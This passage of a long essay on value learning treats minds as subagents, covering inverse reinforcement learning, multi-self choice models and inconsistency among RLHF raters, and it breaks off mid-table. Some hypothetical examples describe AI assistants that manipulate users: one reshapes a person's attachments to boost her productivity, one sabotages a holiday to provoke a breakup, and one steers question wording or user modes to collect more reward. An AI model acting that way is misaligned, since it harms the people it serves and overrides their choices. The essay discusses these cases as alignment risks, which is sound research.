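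A commenter asked if the important question was simply whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy had the right goals, and worried that AI alignment researchers rely too much on formal methods. Kulveit replied that the whole need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, but less than its members do.

Kulveit also argued that precise definitions hold up better as AI systems become more capable. A developer could train a model to minimise a mathematical measure of its prediction error, or could tell it in ordinary language to make what it reads less surprising. If training relied heavily on the verbal instruction, the model's understanding of "surprising" might drift far from ours. He thinks the same could happen to a verbal description of how values ought to develop.

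The commenter then rejected the premise, arguing that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. They said the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. They expected the first artificial general intelligence to have components with different abilities and tendencies, but not components that resembled agents.

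Kulveit's reasons for wanting the mathematics don't answer this objection, because such a theory could be valuable for companies and states even if it were wrong about brains. The objection seems right so far for hunger and thirst, since set points, forecasts and drive weights explain the experiments without attributing strategies to anything. Talk of subagents would be justified if it predicted behaviour that those quantities could not.

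### Many models, few subagents

In a related exchange about how an AI system might model human preferences, one participant compared using many partial models, which mostly agree in familiar situations and diverge in new ones, to describing a person as several subagents. The other replied that any physical system can be described in several ways. We can model a thermostat as a circuit or as something that wants the room at 20 degrees, but reconciling the two models doesn't require the thermostat's parts to bargain with each other.

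Some partial models of a person would contain subagents, but many would describe only a simple pattern or a set of already combined preferences. One participant expected something like 10,000 mostly overlapping models, whereas people who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen distinct ones.

One example is the trolley problem, in which someone decides whether to divert a runaway trolley, which would save several people but kill another. "Save people" and "don't kill people" conflict, but the participant didn't expect to settle this by pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. Two considerations can favor opposite choices without either having a strategy.

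### Inner conflict and self-control

Feeling torn is weak evidence for subagents, because a single planner could also hesitate when two options have almost the same total value, especially if it keeps revising its estimates. Kulveit's observation that people "defect against themselves" is more specific, since it concerns outcomes that seem bad for every part. But poor forecasts or changes in the weight of each drive could also produce these outcomes.

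People hide tempting things from themselves, reward themselves for doing chores, and psych themselves up. The participant who doubted that most models contain subagents thought these self-control tactics do look like the work of subagents.

Yet a single planner can do the same if it predicts how its values will change. Suppose Maya, at eight o'clock, values an evening on her phone at 4 and a good night's sleep at 6. She knows that by ten the phone will be worth 8 to her and she will stay up. The nuisance of locking it in a drawer is worth −1 to her, so at eight this plan is worth 6 − 1 = 5, compared with 4 for leaving the phone out. If she looks for the key at ten, the same planner is working with different values. Her tactics show that her values at eight conflict with her values at ten, but they don't show that two agents coexist in her brain.

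### What successful therapy would show

Internal Family Systems therapy seems to offer better evidence, because therapists and patients work directly with parts. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) studied an online group programme for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. They describe parts as self-organising patterns that show up in emotions, thoughts, sensations and behaviour, much like the schemas of other psychological theories. That description would also fit a habit, but they add that a part has its own history, motivations, beliefs and fears, which makes it close to a small person.

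The programme lasted 16 weeks and included six to eight individual sessions. Patients learned to see a reaction as a part and ask why it was there, until they could regard it with compassion. They then revisited traumatic memories in their imagination.

Thirty people enrolled and 24 completed the study. Afterwards their PTSD symptoms had decreased, and they scored higher on a combined measure of self-compassion and decentering, the ability to observe one's thoughts and feelings from some distance. Symptoms tended to decrease more in those whose scores rose more.

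There was no control group, so the improvement could have come from the passage of time, therapists' attention or the group's support. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) also had no control group. It enrolled ten people with both PTSD and a substance use disorder, and mainly tested whether the programme was practical and acceptable to patients.

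A successful randomised trial would show that the therapy helps more than whatever the control group received. It would not show that parts are agents, because the therapy also includes compassion, attention to the body and imagined exposure to traumatic memories, any of which might help. A better trial would give two groups the same exercises, with one group speaking of parts with intentions and the other of reactions and memories. Still, the first group might do better only because people find it easier to be kind to something they imagine as a person, which could help even if parts are not agents.

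### How to recognise a rival

A competing signal changes when its own variable or its expected reward changes. A strategic rival would also respond to what it expected another subsystem to do, even if its own needs stayed the same. Evidence that a mouse's hunger subsystem is strategic would have to include a change in that subsystem's own signal. Seeing the mouse eat early when it expects thirst to interrupt its meal isn't enough, because a single planner would do that too.

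Experimenters could test whether a mouse's hunger subsystem responds to competition from thirst by activating its thirst neurons at predictable times, so that thirst repeatedly interrupts its meals. For a second group of mice, a door would close in front of the food to interrupt the same meals. Infusing food into the stomach could keep the two groups' energy deficits equal. If hunger neurons respond only to need and expected food, their activity should be the same in both groups. If it rose more in the first group, before the thirst neurons became active, the hunger subsystem might be responding to the competition.

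An inborn connection from thirst to hunger could produce the same rise, so the experimenters would then reverse the incentives by making an interruption longer whenever the hunger neurons were very active before it. A subsystem that adapts its means to its goal would learn to lower that activity, while a fixed connection would keep raising it.

A subsystem could pass that test through trial-and-error learning alone, so showing that it models another subsystem would require stronger evidence. The experimenters could teach the mouse, while it had no food, that a new tone means thirst will come sooner. They could then play the tone before a meal for the first time. If the hunger signal immediately changed in the direction that secured more food, the hunger subsystem would be acting on a prediction about the thirst subsystem. The experimenters would still have to show that the prediction came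 from the hunger subsystem and not from a planner that serves both needs.

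## Can the subsystems be recovered from behaviour?

Maya eats dinner alone on Monday, and on Tuesday she skips dinner to go to a party. A developer who wants to know what she values could use inverse reinforcement learning, with one fixed reward for dinner and another for the party. One of her choices would then count as a mistake, Tuesday's if dinner has the higher reward and Monday's if the party does.

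Suppose that Maya dines alone on seven evenings out of ten and goes to a party on the other three. A common version of the method assumes that people are noisily rational, so the odds of choosing one option over another are e to the power of the difference in reward. The best fit then gives dinner a reward ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than a party, and the model treats the three parties as noise. It predicts a 70% chance of dinner every evening, even when Maya has seen nobody for two days. An AI assistant that maximised this reward would always order dinner.

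Assuming noise does have one advantage, which Demski pointed out in the discussion of *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. If the probability of an action rises smoothly with its utility, values are easier to extract, because how often a person chooses one option over another shows how strongly she prefers it. Perfectly consistent choices would show only which option she prefers.

A model with two needs can explain Maya's choices on both evenings without assuming that either was a mistake. Suppose dinner supplies 6 units of food and the party supplies 6 units of company. If her drive weights on Monday are 2 for food and 1 for company, dinner is worth 12 and the party 6. If the weights are reversed on Tuesday, the party is worth 12 and dinner 6.

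The single-reward model failed because it left out Maya's needs. One fixed reward function could fit both evenings if its inputs included how hungry and how lonely she was, but the developer can't observe either. If the weights could take any value on any evening, the two-need model could fit any choice after the fact, so it wouldn't predict her next one. To make predictions, the developer has to tie the weights to something observable, such as the hours since Maya last ate or last saw a friend.

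### What choices can't reveal about the weights

Even if a model with two needs is correct, Maya's choices don't determine its weights and rewards separately. A weight of 2 and a reward of 6 give a value of 12, and so do a weight of 4 and a reward of 3. If the developer doubles the weight for company and halves every reward that company brings, the model predicts the same choices. More observations don't help, because each choice depends only on the product of weight and reward.

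The developer can still learn by what factor the weight changes. If it doubles between Monday and Tuesday, it goes from 1 to 2 on one description and from 2 to 4 on the other. Either description is fine for predicting what Maya will do. But on one, she is desperate for company and the party offers little, while on the other, she is mildly lonely and the party offers a lot. The difference matters to anyone who wants to compare her loneliness with someone else's, or to balance her needs differently than she does.

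### Values or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more serious problem. It divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

Three absurd explanations fit Maya's behaviour perfectly:

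| What she wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: every outcome has a reward of 0 | She does what she does, whatever the rewards are |
| Whatever she does: each action she takes has a reward of 1, and all others 0 | She always takes the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite: each action she takes has a reward of −1, and all others 0 | She always takes the lowest immediate reward |

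Any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add no information.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Here the natural measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any program that describes Maya's needs and biases also determines her behaviour. A few more lines can compute that behaviour and assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits, in any reasonable programming language.

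Choosing the simplest program also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative. Suppose one program models Maya as wanting company and being fairly good at getting it, and another models her as wanting to avoid company and being equally bad at avoiding it. The two programs are about equally simple, because they differ by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to give the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

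Dividing Maya into subsystems adds to the ambiguity. If the weight for company and the rewards from company both change sign, their product stays the same, so the developer could interpret her desire for company as an aversion without changing anything about food. Requiring all weights to be positive would prevent this, but modelling rats that have more than enough salt seems to require a negative weight.

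Solving this problem requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The fairly weak assumption that people get what they want more often than the opposite rules out the possibility that Maya wants to avoid company and always fails. It is harder to find an assumption that separates a need from a bias. If Maya accepts every invitation and often regrets it, she may have a strong need for company or a habit of saying yes.

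### How many selves explain a set of choices?

Economists have also asked, without assuming that anyone makes mistakes, how many rankings of the options are needed to explain a person's choices when no single ranking can. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) count a choice as explained if the chosen option is the best available according to at least one of the rankings. This is like a mind in which the subsystems take turns and one of them makes each choice.

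Consider again Maya's choice between a feast alone, a walk with friends and supper with a neighbour. Suppose she chooses the supper when all three are available. Then two rankings can explain anything she does when only two of them are available:

1. Supper, feast, walk
2. Walk, feast, supper

The second ranking explains a preference for the feast over the supper, and the first explains the reverse. The same goes for the other pairs. There are 24 possible patterns of choice, with three ways to choose from the full set and two ways to choose from each of the three pairs. Only 6 of the 24 can come from a single ranking, but each of the 24 can be explained by some pair of rankings. So the fact that two selves can explain Maya's choices between three options is no evidence that she has two selves.

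With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices. But as N grows, the share of patterns that fewer rankings can explain falls towards zero. It would therefore be a striking regularity if two rankings explained all of a person's choices among 20 options.

Choices that fit two different rankings do not show that a person has two subsystems. In a standard example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the diner may have only one motive, to eat well, and take frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen.

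The number of rankings can also be far too high. Someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake has one ranking and a simple rule, but with 16 slices it takes log₂ 16 = 4 rankings to explain the choices. It takes even more to explain a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 candidates, the number is above 40 and at most 91, according to formulas from Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter may be better explained as balancing two opposed considerations each time. So if a brain adds up the values from two subsystems and often chooses a compromise, a method that assigns each choice to one subsystem could find dozens of subsystems.

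Models in which several selves jointly determine each choice can also explain too much. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that such a model typically has no testable implications if the number of selves is unlimited, even when the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. The number of selves needed is related to how often a person violates the condition that an option chosen from a large set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. In the working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they find that under one further assumption about how preferences combine, a model generally needs at most five selves per violation.

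A theory of subsystems can therefore be wrong only if it limits their number, and that limit must come from something other than the choices the theory explains. Neuroscience might supply one, for example by finding separate neurons for hunger and thirst. A researcher can also restrict when each self takes over. In a doctoral thesis, Petralia examines a model in which the most noticeable item on a menu determines which ranking applies. If the items have a consistent order of noticeability, the model is testable and rules out most patterns of choice. Restricting how the selves resolve their conflicts could also help. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz explain people's tendency to choose intermediate options as a bargain between their selves, which is more specific than claiming that several selves are involved.

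### Recovering three goals from the way people walk

Zhang and colleagues show what is possible when researchers fix the number of modules in advance. They analysed the movements of 25 undergraduates who wore virtual-reality headsets and walked through a simulated room of about 8.5 by 7.3 metres. A grey path led across the room, with 12 blue spheres as targets and 12 red cubes as obstacles. Each participant walked through the room four times under each of four instructions:

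- follow the path
- follow the path and avoid the obstacles
- follow the path and collect the targets
- do all three

There was no payment. Touching an object produced a fanfare or a buzzer if it mattered to the task, and only a soft pop if it didn't. The path and the objects were in different places each time.

The model has one module each for the path, targets and obstacles, and values each object with the same discounting formula as before, r × γᵈ. It adds up these values for each of 16 directions and assumes that walkers are noisily rational. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the rewards (r) and discount factors (γ) that made the observed steps most likely.

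Comparing a target's contribution at different distances separates its reward r from the discount factor γ. If a target contributes 9 from one step away and 7.29 from three steps away, the ratio is γ² = 0.81, so γ is 0.9 and r is 10. But the formula also multiplies the reward by a factor for how consistently the walker takes the best direction. Someone with twice the reward and half the consistency would walk the same way. The estimates therefore give only the relative sizes of the rewards, unless the researchers assume a value for consistency, as they did.

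The model predicted the direction of every step in each walk, using estimates from the same person's other three walks under the same instruction. The table below gives the average error in degrees. Choosing directions at random would give about 90.

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No modules, fixed discount factor | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
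| Modules, discount factor fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Modules, rewards fixed at 1, 0 or −1 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modules, both estimated | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

The modular models clearly did better than the one without modules, which had to learn about a much larger set of situations from only about 100 steps per walk. The comparison therefore shows that modules make good use of limited data, but not that the brain has them.

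Estimating the size of the rewards helped much less. The model in the third row used a reward of 1 for the path and any relevant targets, −1 for relevant obstacles, and 0 for anything the instructions didn't mention. It was slightly better than the full model when participants only had to follow the path, and nearly as good when they also had to avoid obstacles. The full model was clearly better only when there were targets to collect, and then by only two or three degrees.

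A better argument for separate modules comes from combining them. Zhang and colleagues took the target reward from the walks with targets, the obstacle reward from the walks with obstacles, and the average of the two path rewards. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and compared them with the rewards they had estimated when participants did all three tasks:

| | Targets | Obstacles | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
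| Combined from the simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

The discount factors matched about as closely. There would be little reason to expect these matches if the modules were only a convenient way to fit each set of walks. However, the estimates were unstable for goals that the instructions left out. Participants also steered around obstacles when nobody had asked them to, perhaps because they do so in real rooms.

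The experimenters chose the three modules by hand, and their instructions to the walkers named the same three goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how walkers divide the task, and that other ways of combining the modules might fit better than adding them. Their method can include a penalty that pushes the rewards of unneeded modules to zero, so a researcher could start with a long list of candidates and see which remain. With only three candidates, the best penalty was close to zero, so the experiment hardly tested this approach.

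Recovering Maya's needs would be harder. The position of every cube was known, but nobody can measure how many steps she is from being respected. Her hunger also changes over an evening, whereas the instructions kept the goals fixed during each walk.

### When a belief looks like a motive

Kulveit gives the example of a person who strongly expects to fail and acts in ways that bring failure about. This is a problem for any method that infers values from behaviour, because the method could easily conclude that she wants to fail, when she might instead want to succeed but believe that trying is useless.

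Suppose Maya doesn't apply for a promotion, and applying would take effort that she values at 2 units. She may value the promotion at 10 and think she has a 10% chance, or value it at 2 and think she has a 50% chance. In both cases the expected benefit is 1, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't apply. A friend who knew how much she wanted the promotion would encourage her in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

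Sometimes other evidence can resolve the ambiguity. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper, Ben, who picks up a tin of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A model that infers beliefs and values together can use other information about Ben. If he has always hated anchovies, a mistake is more likely. This is harder for Kulveit's person, because her expectation of failure may affect everything she does.

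Demski replied to Kulveit that standard decision theory already has a large problem of this kind, and cited the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation as an illustration. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, preferences rank pieces of news. A piece of news is worth the average value of the outcomes it leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. Two different combinations of beliefs and values can then produce exactly the same ranking. Here are two versions of Maya, who has already applied for the promotion and is waiting to hear:

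| Outcome | Probability, version 1 | Value, version 1 | Probability, version 2 | Value, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| No change | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Humiliation | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |

The second version is more optimistic but minds humiliation more. For each outcome, probability times value is the same in both versions (0.25, 0 and −0.25). The news that she has not been humiliated is worth 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 to the first version and 0.25/0.875 = 0.29 to the second. Both rank it below news of a promotion and above no news, and they rank every other piece of news the same way too.

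Kulveit answered that the rotation allows a much more limited set of transformations and preserves the structure of decisions. This seems right. Humiliation is the worst outcome in both versions, so a rotation can't turn someone who dreads failure into someone who seeks it.

Even this limited ambiguity can do harm if an AI system combines Maya's values with more accurate beliefs of its own. Suppose the system calculates that a bold plan has a 60% chance of promotion and a 40% chance of humiliation. With the values from version 1, the plan is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is better than no change. With the values from version 2, it is worth 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the system should advise against it. The developer could distinguish the versions by offering Maya gambles whose odds she accepts, such as coin tosses, but career decisions rarely have such clear odds.

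### Evidence from outside the choices

Deprivation can change one part of the calculation by a roughly known amount, as distance did for the walkers. Suppose Maya normally chooses dinner over the party half the time, so food and company contribute equally. After a missed lunch that doubles her weight for food, she chooses dinner 88% of the time. For a noisily rational chooser, that means food now contributes about 2 more than company. Doubling the weight added food's original contribution, so food and company each contributed about 2 before she missed lunch.

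This works only if missing lunch leaves her need for company unchanged, which may not hold because hunger inhibits some other motives. The developer also has to know from bodily measurements that the weight doubled rather than, say, tripled. Researchers can record from hunger neurons in mice while the animals choose, and use the activity as an independent measure of the weight. For human hunger, hormones and blood sugar would be a rough substitute. Nobody has identified a comparable signal for status, and depriving people of status to find one would be hard to justify.

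Physiology doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions either. We still have to assume that the activity of hunger neurons represents a need the mouse is trying to satisfy, not a malfunction that makes it eat against its interests. But this assumption is much easier to defend once we know that the activity rises when energy stores fall.

Response times could show whether Maya's choices on the two evenings were noise. People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. If dinner and the party were nearly tied on both evenings, she should have hesitated each time. If she decided at once both times, a change in her needs is a better explanation. A slow choice is harder to interpret, since she might have been tired or stopped to check the bus times.

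Kulveit suggests watching other people as well. Much of a person's motivation may come from simulating what the people around them want. If Maya is one of five close friends, her actions may partly reflect what she thinks the other four would like. It could then be easier to learn values from the whole group, by separating what all five share from what is particular to each. He also proposes an "inverse game theory" that would infer players' objectives from how they interact, which might apply to subsystems too.

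### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met the cousin. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. He argues that most human values serve more basic ones, and that this rational structure makes them much easier to infer than their apparent variety suggests.

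In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She believes that her risk is 40% without a vaccination and 10% with one. The vaccination is then worth −1 − (−4) = 3 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to her behaviour might assign a reward to being vaccinated in itself. The inferred rewards would then leave out her reason to wash her hands as well.

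This structure would suit a mind with a few subsystems that track basic variables. Given how much Maya needs food, company and respect, and how she thinks the world works, a learner could predict her attitude to a party or a job she had never considered. But the learner needs information about beliefs, because different combinations of basic values and beliefs can produce the same attitude. Miriam, for example, would also value the vaccination at 3 if she valued the flu at −6 and thought the vaccine cut her risk by 50 percentage points. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when a person smokes because he thinks smoking is harmless.

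The argument assumes that people are good enough at reasoning from ends to means. This is a normative assumption, so the argument doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It also works best if people don't come to value the means for their own sake. If praise becomes rewarding in itself after years of leading to other good things, as in some accounts of status, Maya may keep seeking it when it no longer serves anything more basic.

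*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes algorithms that learn several values separately. They estimate how well a given action in a given situation serves each value, and how much weight each agent gives to each value. The model keeps a separate reward for each value and adds these rewards up using the agent's weights, much as the walking model adds up its modules. The algorithms learn from observed behaviour and from comparisons between pairs of action sequences.

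Someone has to give the algorithms a list of value labels first, just as the experimenters chose the path, targets and obstacles, so the algorithms do not discover which values there are. These are moral values that people can name, and they needn't correspond to any subsystem in the brain. Because each agent has its own set of weights, the model would have to treat Maya on Monday and Maya on Tuesday as two agents, unless it also included her hunger and loneliness.

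Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the algorithms on a simulated team of firefighters and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the quickest route is usually also the safest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether she cares more about speed or safety. Company and status are also hard to separate, because most parties offer both. A developer would need to see Maya choose between an evening with old friends who can't improve her reputation and a reception where important people will notice her but nobody will really talk to her.

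## What should a value learner aim at when the parts disagree?

Even if a developer could identify a person's subsystems and measure how strongly each one influences the person's choices, an AI system serving that person would still need a rule for what to do when the subsystems conflict.

Nina wants to finish her degree and keep the friends who distract her from it. Of her six free evenings a week, she spends four with her friends and two at her desk on her phone, neither writing nor seeing anyone. An AI assistant manages her calendar, and its developer has to decide what it should aim at. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit lists four possible targets.

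### Four targets for one student

One target is what Nina approves of without being asked. The assistant accepts an invitation for her, sees that she looks pleased, and accepts more. It learns only the outcome of her inner conflict, so the subsystem that usually loses doesn't influence the assistant. Kulveit adds that inner conflict can stop people from expressing approval or disapproval at all. If Nina doesn't react to a suggestion because she is torn, the assistant could easily conclude that she is indifferent.

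Another target is what Nina says when the assistant asks her. An example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Demski's example, a machine that watches someone drink coffee would learn to drink coffee under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but would learn to help the person make it under the cooperative version. If the assistant asks Nina whether she wants to graduate this year, she sincerely says yes, and if it asks whether to tell her friend Priya that she will miss the birthday party, she just as sincerely says no.

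These two targets can merge in practice. Even an assistant that never asks questions can show Nina a photo of her friends and record how she reacts.

The assistant could instead learn to predict the whole of Nina, including how she resolves her conflicts. For example, it might train a large neural network on years of her messages and choices. A good enough model would predict that she will waste Thursday evening at her desk, but she doesn't want the assistant to help her do that. Kulveit also mentions the risk of "mind crimes", since a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

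Finally, the assistant could try to do what Nina wants it to do, which may differ from what she wants in general. She may want to go out tonight and still want a reminder about her deadline. But her conflict can affect these instructions too. On Sunday she tells the assistant to ignore whatever she says on Friday night, and on Friday night she tells it to ignore Sunday's plan. Whichever instruction it follows, she will confirm that it is doing the right thing if it checks with her on the day of the week she gave that instruction. Kulveit calls this kind of self-confirming result a fixed point, and he sees no guarantee that there is only one. He also finds it harder to see how anyone could establish that a system is aligned in this way.

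Demski found the list confusing because he had expected more familiar options, such as people's stated preferences or the preferences their choices reveal. His confusion was reasonable, since Nina's approval and her answers are two kinds of evidence about her, and the assistant can't use either to decide what to do when the evidence conflicts.

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) presents a simplified model of a person. The parts have different goals but share a world model, and an arbitration procedure resolves their disagreements. An AI system could align with the output of the procedure, with the parts, or with the whole arrangement.

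Aligning a value learner with the output of the subagents can harm the subagents themselves. In one example, someone asks an assistant to help her be more productive at work. The assistant calculates that she would work more if she stopped caring about her friends, family, sport and art, so it tries to make her stop caring about them. Nina could lose her friends in the same way if she asked for help with her thesis.

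Aligning with the parts can override what the person has decided. In another example, someone asks an assistant for a nice place to spend a holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that the couple should break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

### How the question can choose who answers

Suppose Nina agrees to study for the evening nine times out of ten when the question mentions graduation, but three times out of ten when it mentions a friend by name. An assistant that uses both wordings equally often will estimate that she wants to study 60% of the time. It could get any figure from 30% to 90% by changing the mix of wordings, without telling her anything false. Kulveit warns that if a person's parts conflict, the result could be quite arbitrary, and the system would have a lot of power to manipulate the person.

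A developer could create an incentive for this by accident. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant with a different reward function for each context. Nina might have one that she can switch between a study mode and a social mode. If the assistant gets a reward of 5 for an evening in study mode and 8 for one in social mode, it gains 3 each evening it persuades her to switch from study to social.

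They suggest a remedy based on Thornley's work on incomplete preferences. The assistant would rank two outcomes only if they involved the same schedule of modes. It would then do its best in whichever mode Nina chose and have no reason to influence her choice. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

### Is inconsistent feedback a sign of conflict?

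Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these raters contradict themselves.

In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request at 0.

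In a second dataset, people sometimes rated the same exchange inconsistently, but most of these inconsistencies don't look like conflict between subsystems. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on different occasions, and they attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion. For example, one person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100.

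They attributed another 14 to opinions that people had formed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. This is the closest the data come to Kulveit's picture, though the two considerations needn't belong to two subsystems. The sample is also small, and sorting the cases required judgement.

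How a developer should treat inconsistent answers depends on their cause. Nina's answers should count for little if she has no opinion, but if they alternate because she cares about two things, a developer who discards them as noise will lose the evidence for both. Discarding inconsistent answers can also bias the results. In the first dataset, less consistent people gave lower harm ratings on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

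Much other recent work is about disagreement between people. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats change within one person mainly as "annotator drift" and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn several values separately, but they define each agent's value system as a single ranking in which any two options are either tied or one is above the other. They therefore allow for disagreement between people but assume that each person has already settled her own conflicts.

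### Learning from the part that talks

An assistant that learns from conversation learns mostly from the part of Nina that talks. Kulveit compares the mind to a conscious rider on a much larger, unconscious elephant. He suspects that the conscious part is heavily involved in tracking social rules and justifying what the person has done. If the assistant asks Nina why she wants a degree, she may give whatever reasons her family considers respectable. An assistant that learned from such answers would learn her society's norms better than her own values.

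Sometimes the developer needs a model to learn norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate a model's responses usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. A model that learns a public standard of harmlessness from these ratings has learned the right thing. Learning norms in place of personal preferences is more hazardous when an assistant is arranging one person's evenings.

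Nina's choices can also depend on what she thinks other people want. Suppose Nina and Priya both slightly prefer to stay in on Tuesdays, so each values an evening at the pub at −1. Each also gives half weight to what she thinks the other wants, and wrongly believes that the other values the evening at 4. Each then values going at −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so they go. An assistant that learned only from Nina would infer that she likes the pub on Tuesdays, and would keep booking evenings that neither of them enjoys. Kulveit warns more generally that a system could learn a bad social equilibrium and then optimise for it.

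A learner that also observed Priya might discover the false belief, especially if its model let each person's utility depend on the other's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such models a partial solution, because they don't show which social influences are appropriate. Nina's concern for Priya, for example, may be one of her deepest values, while her wish for a degree may come from pressure that she would reject if she thought about it.

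### When a copy of the person thinks for longer

If the assistant has a model of the whole of Nina, the developer could run that model with more computing power to find out what she would decide after more thought. Kulveit sees two problems with this.

The first is that some subsystems may benefit more than others from extra computation. Suppose the model can look ten weeks ahead, the degree is worth 100 but is twenty weeks away, and time with friends is worth 4 a week. The model compares 40 from friends with nothing from the degree. If it looks twenty weeks ahead, it compares 80 with 100 and chooses the degree. This seems like an improvement, but the extra computation could also distort the comparison. The effect of a degree on Nina's salary decades from now is fairly easy to estimate, while the value of an old friend to her is much harder. A faster model might therefore improve the first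 estimate and leave the second no better.

The outcome can also change when every subsystem gains equally. Suppose that on each of the twenty evenings before a deadline, Nina's thesis and friendship subsystems face the same prisoner's dilemma as Maya's work and rest subsystems. Each gets 3 if both give ground and 1 if both press, but on any single evening each does better by pressing.

Subsystems that look only a few evenings ahead may keep giving ground, because pressing today would provoke the other to press tomorrow. But if both can reason as far as the last evening, and each knows that the other can too, both will press on that evening because the other can't respond later. Giving ground the evening before therefore brings no later benefit, so they press on that evening too, and so on back to the first. The copy of Nina that thinks further ahead would then be more divided than Nina is,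 with each subsystem getting 20 × 1 = 20 in total instead of 20 × 3 = 60.

### Would a fair division solve the problem?

Demski was more optimistic. He wrote that being able to see the mind as a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, would be "a win". He thought it would not be too hard to align an AI system with such a collection, provided there was a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among its members. Kulveit had granted that the subagents should easily agree on some things, such as avoiding a horrible death.

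One way to settle the rest is to add up utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports this. Suppose several parties and a machine all maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever all the parties prefer. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

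Suppose Nina's thesis subsystem gains 1 from each evening of work, and her friendship subsystem gains 1 from each evening with friends. However she divides all six evenings between the two, the total is 6. If the friendship scale were twice as large, spending all six evenings with friends would give the highest total. As with weights and rewards, Nina's choices may not determine the scales.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that avoids comparing scales. It chooses the division with the highest product of gains, where each party's gain is measured from what it would get without an agreement. Doubling one scale doubles every product, so the best division stays the same. But the result depends on the starting point:

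| Without an agreement | Nash's division |
| --- | --- |
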